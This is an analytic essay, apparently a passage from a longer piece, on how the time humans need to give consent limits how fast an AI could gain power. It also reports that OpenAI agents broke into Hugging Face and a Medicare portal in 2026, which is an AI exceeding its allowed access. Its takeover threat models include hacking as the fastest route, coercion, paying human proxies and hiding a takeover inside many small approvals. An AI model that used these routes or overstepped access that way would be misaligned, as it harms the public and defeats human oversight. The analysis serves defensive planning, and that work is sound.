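AI could shorten the time she needs by answering her questions at midnight, so she doesn't have to wait for an appointment. But if she is pressed to decide sooner, her consent may not be real. If the whole process used to take 200 days and she wants 10 days to think and talk to her family, it can go at most 20 times as fast.

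## How far does the cap slow an AI's rise to power?

How much the cap slows a power-seeking AI, or a person using AI to gain power, depends on how they go about gaining money, allies, public office or control of machines. Some methods, such as winning an election, need people's consent, and people can take time to give it. A woman deciding whether to donate a kidney, for example, can take ten days however fast the hospital's AI is. Other methods, such as breaking into a computer, don't need consent, so waiting for it doesn't slow them down.

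### Routes that need consent, and routes that don't

Gaining public office is usually slow. An AI would need a human candidate, who would have to win a nomination and an election, then wait to take office. The law often fixes the dates, so even a perfect campaign wouldn't make the election happen sooner.

How long it takes people to agree depends less on how many of them there are than on whether they have to do it one after another. Fifty million people can vote on the same day, while a permit that needs five signatures in turn can take months. Alliances often form in sequence, because people want to know who else has joined. If 20 army officers will each back a coup only after the previous one has, and each takes two days to decide, recruiting them all takes 40 days. An AI could talk to all 20 at once, but each would still wait for the previous one to commit.

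How quickly an AI can get money depends on the method. Starting a company is slow because it has to persuade investors, hire staff and win customers. Trading shares is faster, since a broker has to open an account but the exchange's computers then match each order in a fraction of a second. An AI that stole money would not have to wait for anyone to agree.

For a threat to work, only the target has to give in. War on the Rocks argues that Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, promises to give nearly anyone the power to coerce that only the strongest governments used to have. "Nearly anyone" was an exaggeration while Anthropic limited access to a small group of trusted US companies, but Yang and Zhang (2026), in Project Syndicate, expect similar abilities to spread widely and quickly.

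| Route | Who has to agree | How much human steps slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a national election | A party, then voters, often on fixed dates | Very much |
| Building a large company | Investors, staff, customers and sometimes regulators | A lot, though customers can decide at the same time |
| Forming an alliance | Each member | A lot, if members wait for one another |
| Trading with money it already has | A broker, once | Hardly at all after the account opens |
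| Making threats | The target | For as long as the target takes to decide |
| Breaking into computers | Nobody | Not at all |

People can also give an AI control before it seeks any, as companies do when they remove human approvals to keep up with competitors. Because they have already consented, the AI doesn't have to wait for their approval when it acts.

If an AI could reach the same position by several plans, the fastest one determines how long it takes, because only one has to work. For example, if winning over a company's board takes six months and breaking into its computers takes a day, an AI that could do either would need only a day.

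However, the quick routes mostly let an AI disrupt things rather than run them. An AI that took over a power station's computers could shut the station down, but to keep it running, the AI would need engineers to maintain the turbines, and they could refuse. Until robots can do such work, an AI would probably need much more human cooperation to keep power than to seize it.

### A race between a plan and a response

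Whether a plan succeeds often depends on whether somebody stops it in time. Suppose a plan to gain power and the response to it each took 100 days before AI. Human steps account for 10 days of the plan but 60 days of the response, perhaps because a government has to consult its ministers, get a court order and persuade its allies. If AI does all the other work instantly, the plan takes 10 days and the response takes 60. If both sides start on the same day, the plan now finishes 50 days before the response, whereas before AI they would have finished together.

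| Speed of AI | Length of the plan | Length of the response | Plan's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 100 days | 100 days | None |
| 2 times as fast | 55 days | 80 days | 25 days |
| 10 times as fast | 19 days | 64 days | 45 days |
| Instant | 10 days | 60 days | 50 days |

If AI does the other work *s* times as fast as people, the lead is 50 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The lead reaches 25 days, half the maximum, when AI doubles the speed of that work, so human steps can determine who wins a contest long before AI becomes extremely fast.

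The side with fewer human steps has the advantage, and that could be the defenders. If an AI's plan to gain power needed 60 days of permits and board meetings, and a bank's fraud team needed only 10 days of human decisions to stop it, the bank would have 50 days to spare.

Defenders usually start after the attacker, though. If they notice the 10-day plan on day 4, they have six days left. A response that needs more than six days of human steps would come too late, however fast the defenders' AI was.

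In computer security, for example, some AI tools now write fixes for the flaws they find and then pass them to a person for review. The review may seem quick to the people doing it, but The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* points out that it is very slow compared with the attackers.

Suppose hackers used to need ten days to exploit a newly announced flaw, while a company needed two days to write a repair and one to review it. The repair was ready a week before the hackers could attack. If AI cuts the hackers' work to an hour and the repair to a minute, but the review still takes a day, the company is exposed for about 23 hours, even though it responds three times as fast as before.

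Yang and Zhang describe much longer delays. Companies set budgets quarterly or annually, their security teams have limited capacity, and updating old business software can take months or years. But the long delays Yang and Zhang cite come from large modernisation projects, and companies can probably repair an urgent flaw much sooner.

### How long people took to respond to two incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates show how long people can take to respond.

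Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* gives most of the Hugging Face dates, citing Reuters. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them. The Medicare dates come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

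| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Discovery | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI staff found evidence of their agent's role on 18–19 July | OpenAI found it in mid-August |
| OpenAI's first contact with the victim | About 20 July | 10 September, in an email that staff read the next day |
| Public disclosure of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September |

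The Hugging Face attack had been over for about a week when the two companies first discussed it. In the Medicare case, Services Australia, which runs the portal, first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the break-in. For roughly 58 of those days, nobody knew about the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation would also examine why the government's systems missed it.

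If software had detected the break-in immediately, the response would still have taken about 38 days, so perfect detection would have made the whole process only about 2.5 times as fast. But those 38 days could have been shorter. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before telling the agencies, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and Services Australia reported the break-in to the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September, four days after reading the email.

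These dates are evidence about human delays, not about an AI trying to gain power. OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers when they got into the Australian systems. People might also have moved faster if they had thought an attack was still going on.

### Why breaking one link can be enough

Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the economic benefits of AI, but he thinks harm could come much sooner. An attacker may need to break only one link in the chain, while getting the full benefit requires people to strengthen almost every link. In a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) published, Jones said his simulations had at first reassured him because they seemed to leave twenty or thirty years to adapt. He became more worried when he realised that the same weak links might not delay dangerous uses of AI.

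The task model shows how uneven the effects can be, for example in an economy where there are 20 equally large tasks, nobody changes jobs, and σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

| Change | Effect on total output |
|---|---|
| One task becomes unlimited | Rises by 2% |
| 17 tasks become unlimited | Rises by 125% |
| One task falls by half | Falls by 8% |
| One task falls by 90% | Falls by 65% |
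| One task stops completely | Falls to zero |

The last row follows from the formula, but few real losses would be so complete. If a card payment network fails, people can use cash, and a hospital that loses mains power can run on a generator for a while. Jones's argument is strongest where a link has no good substitute and takes a long time to repair.

Yang and Zhang give the example of the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran restricted shipments of fuel, fertiliser and aluminium during its 2026 war with the United States. Although Iran was much weaker, it disrupted the world economy by closing one sea route, which helped push President Trump towards a ceasefire. Iran turned the damage into bargaining power, as an AI would have to if it wanted more than destruction. But that took weeks, and Iran already had the drones and other weapons to threaten ships.

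Another of Jones's examples, an attack that wipes out a bank's balances, is less convincing as a lasting disaster. Banks keep backups, and staff could restore the balances from them unless the attacker had destroyed those too. Even if the attack stopped a country's entire economy for a day, the country would lose only about 0.3% of a year's output. Slow human steps would make the damage far worse if repairs took six months because each one had to go through several committees.

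Backups also help less when they share a flaw. If three payment systems each have a 10% chance of failing in an attack and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. That chance could be as high as 10% if all three run the same vulnerable software.

An attack is also a chain of steps, though, and defenders may need to block only one of them. A scheme to steal money, for example, fails if the bank freezes the final transfer. If an attack has five steps that each work 80% of the time, it succeeds about a third of the time. An attacker who can try three times without anyone noticing has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, so the defenders' advantage depends on catching failed attempts.

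Some attacks also have slow steps. Jones worries that an AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but he acknowledges that the person might still need a laboratory to make it. The harm could take time and still come sooner than the benefits of AI.

### Preparing in advance and saying no

Defenders can take many of their human steps before an attack begins. A government could decide today who may disconnect a power grid from the internet, and a court could agree on a procedure for urgent orders. If making such decisions early removed 55 of the 60 days of human steps in the earlier example, the response would take 5 days with instant AI, half as long as the plan.

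Some of this preparation already exists. Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that cybersecurity agencies and infrastructure operators have instructions ready for hacks, outages and other failures, but lack a plan to prevent public panic. An AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage at first, so engineers could start the usual repairs without knowing the cause. The resemblance could also mislead them, because restarting a server doesn't help much if the attacker still has the password.

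People can also refuse, which the speedup ceiling doesn't account for. A bank can reject a suspicious payment, and voters can choose another candidate. A faster AI can ask sooner and still be refused. If a plan needs ten people to agree, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all ten will agree only about 35% of the time.

If one person refuses an AI's request, it could ask others, but each new request gives somebody a chance to raise the alarm. Refusal protects people only if they understand what they are deciding. A bank clerk might turn down an AI's request for an account but open one for a person the AI has paid. A board that would never hand over its whole company might agree to 50 small changes that together have the same effect.

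A veto can also block a response to an AI. If seven governments must all agree before they act, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, they act less than half the time. A veto favours whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. Before an AI has any power, vetoes usually favour the people it threatens. Once the AI runs a country's payment system, one minister's objection could stop the government from switching it off.

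### What a tenfold speedup would mean

Even if an AI had to use routes to power that need people's consent, the cap might not leave people much time. A cap of tenfold, about the speedup Amodei expects for biology, would still fit ten years of change into one. A company that doubles in size every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. At ten times the pace, it would double about every five weeks and grow a thousandfold in one year.

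If an AI rose to power in one year, elections and new laws would come too rarely to keep up. Americans elect a president every four years, so any ten-year rise would span at least two presidential elections, but most one-year rises would span none. Conversable Economist lists political change among the slow steps that could delay the economic effects of AI, and laws to restrain a powerful AI also depend on political change. If a parliament started work on such a law when the AI began its rise and took three years to pass it, the law would come seven years before the end of a ten-year rise but two years after the end of a one-year rise.
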